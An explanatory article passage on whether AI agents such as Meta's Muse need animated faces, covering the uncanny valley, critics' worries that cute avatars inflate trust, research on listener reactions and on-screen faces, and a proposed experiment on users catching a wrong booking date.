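A cartoon may even have an advantage. In 1970, the roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people warm to robots as they become more humanlike, until a near-perfect likeness feels eerie. This drop in affinity is now called the uncanny valley. Fast Company's *The future of holographic AI* (2026) describes how Razer, a maker of gaming hardware, chose stylized characters for its Project Ava assistant to avoid this effect, but also predicts that people will gravitate toward realistic faces once developers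 get past the eerie stage. Muse users can also choose human characters, and realism matters more for those.

### Does an agent need a face?

Critics objected to Jolly before it could hold a conversation. Fear (2026), in *Meta’s new AI avatar is making me feel infantilised*, called the avatar a distraction from the bigger picture. Bode (2026), in *Meta's Latest AI Product Is A Terrifying And Hilarious Mess*, argued that the cute character is the face of an agent with sweeping access to people's data, made by a company that earns its money from advertising. Ed Zitron, a public relations executive and critic of the AI industry, told Fortune that the mascots were "entirely marketing".

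Justin Joseph, who teaches public relations at Boston University, made a more specific argument in the same article, *A Clippy marketing moment with Muse* (Sataua, 2026). He argued that people may infer from a cute, friendly character that the agent behind it is safe and trustworthy before they have had much chance to judge its work. In a Vogue Business survey that Sataua cites, 72% of respondents said they wouldn't share their card details. A friendly character could make people less wary without making the agent any more reliable.

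The main argument for the visible reactions Meta promotes is that they show users Muse is following. Research on human conversation supports the idea. In *Listeners as co-narrators* (2000), Bavelas, Coates and Johnson had people tell a stranger a story about a narrow escape. Some of the listeners were secretly counting words that began with "t". These listeners reacted less to the events of the story, and the people speaking to them told it less well, especially at the end.

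In that experiment, though, the useful reactions, such as a wince at the moment of danger, depended on the story. An avatar that nods at every pause would look attentive even if the voice model had misheard the whole request, so the user might feel understood and not check whether it had heard correctly.

Experiments with on-screen characters suggest that adding a face has small benefits. Yee, Bailenson and Rickertsen (2007) combined 25 studies in *A meta-analysis of the impact of the inclusion and realism of human-like faces* and found that adding a face explained only about 2.5% of the variation in results. It improved people's opinions more than their performance. Those characters were much cruder than Muse's, so a live avatar may do better.

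A visible signal doesn't have to be a face. OpenAI told Fortune that animated cues let users see when one of its Dots is working, and that different appearances help people tell several agents apart. Users can also skip choosing a character. A line of text such as "Searching for hotels, Friday 11 December" would be less charming than an animated character, but it would let users spot a wrong date.

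An experiment could test whether the avatar's face distracts people. Researchers would give users the same booking task with voice only, with the avatar, or with a written list of the agent's actions, and put a wrong date in the final approval request. If more people approved the wrong date with the avatar on screen, that would strongly support the critics. If fewer did, that would be better evidence for the avatar than any demonstration Meta has released.
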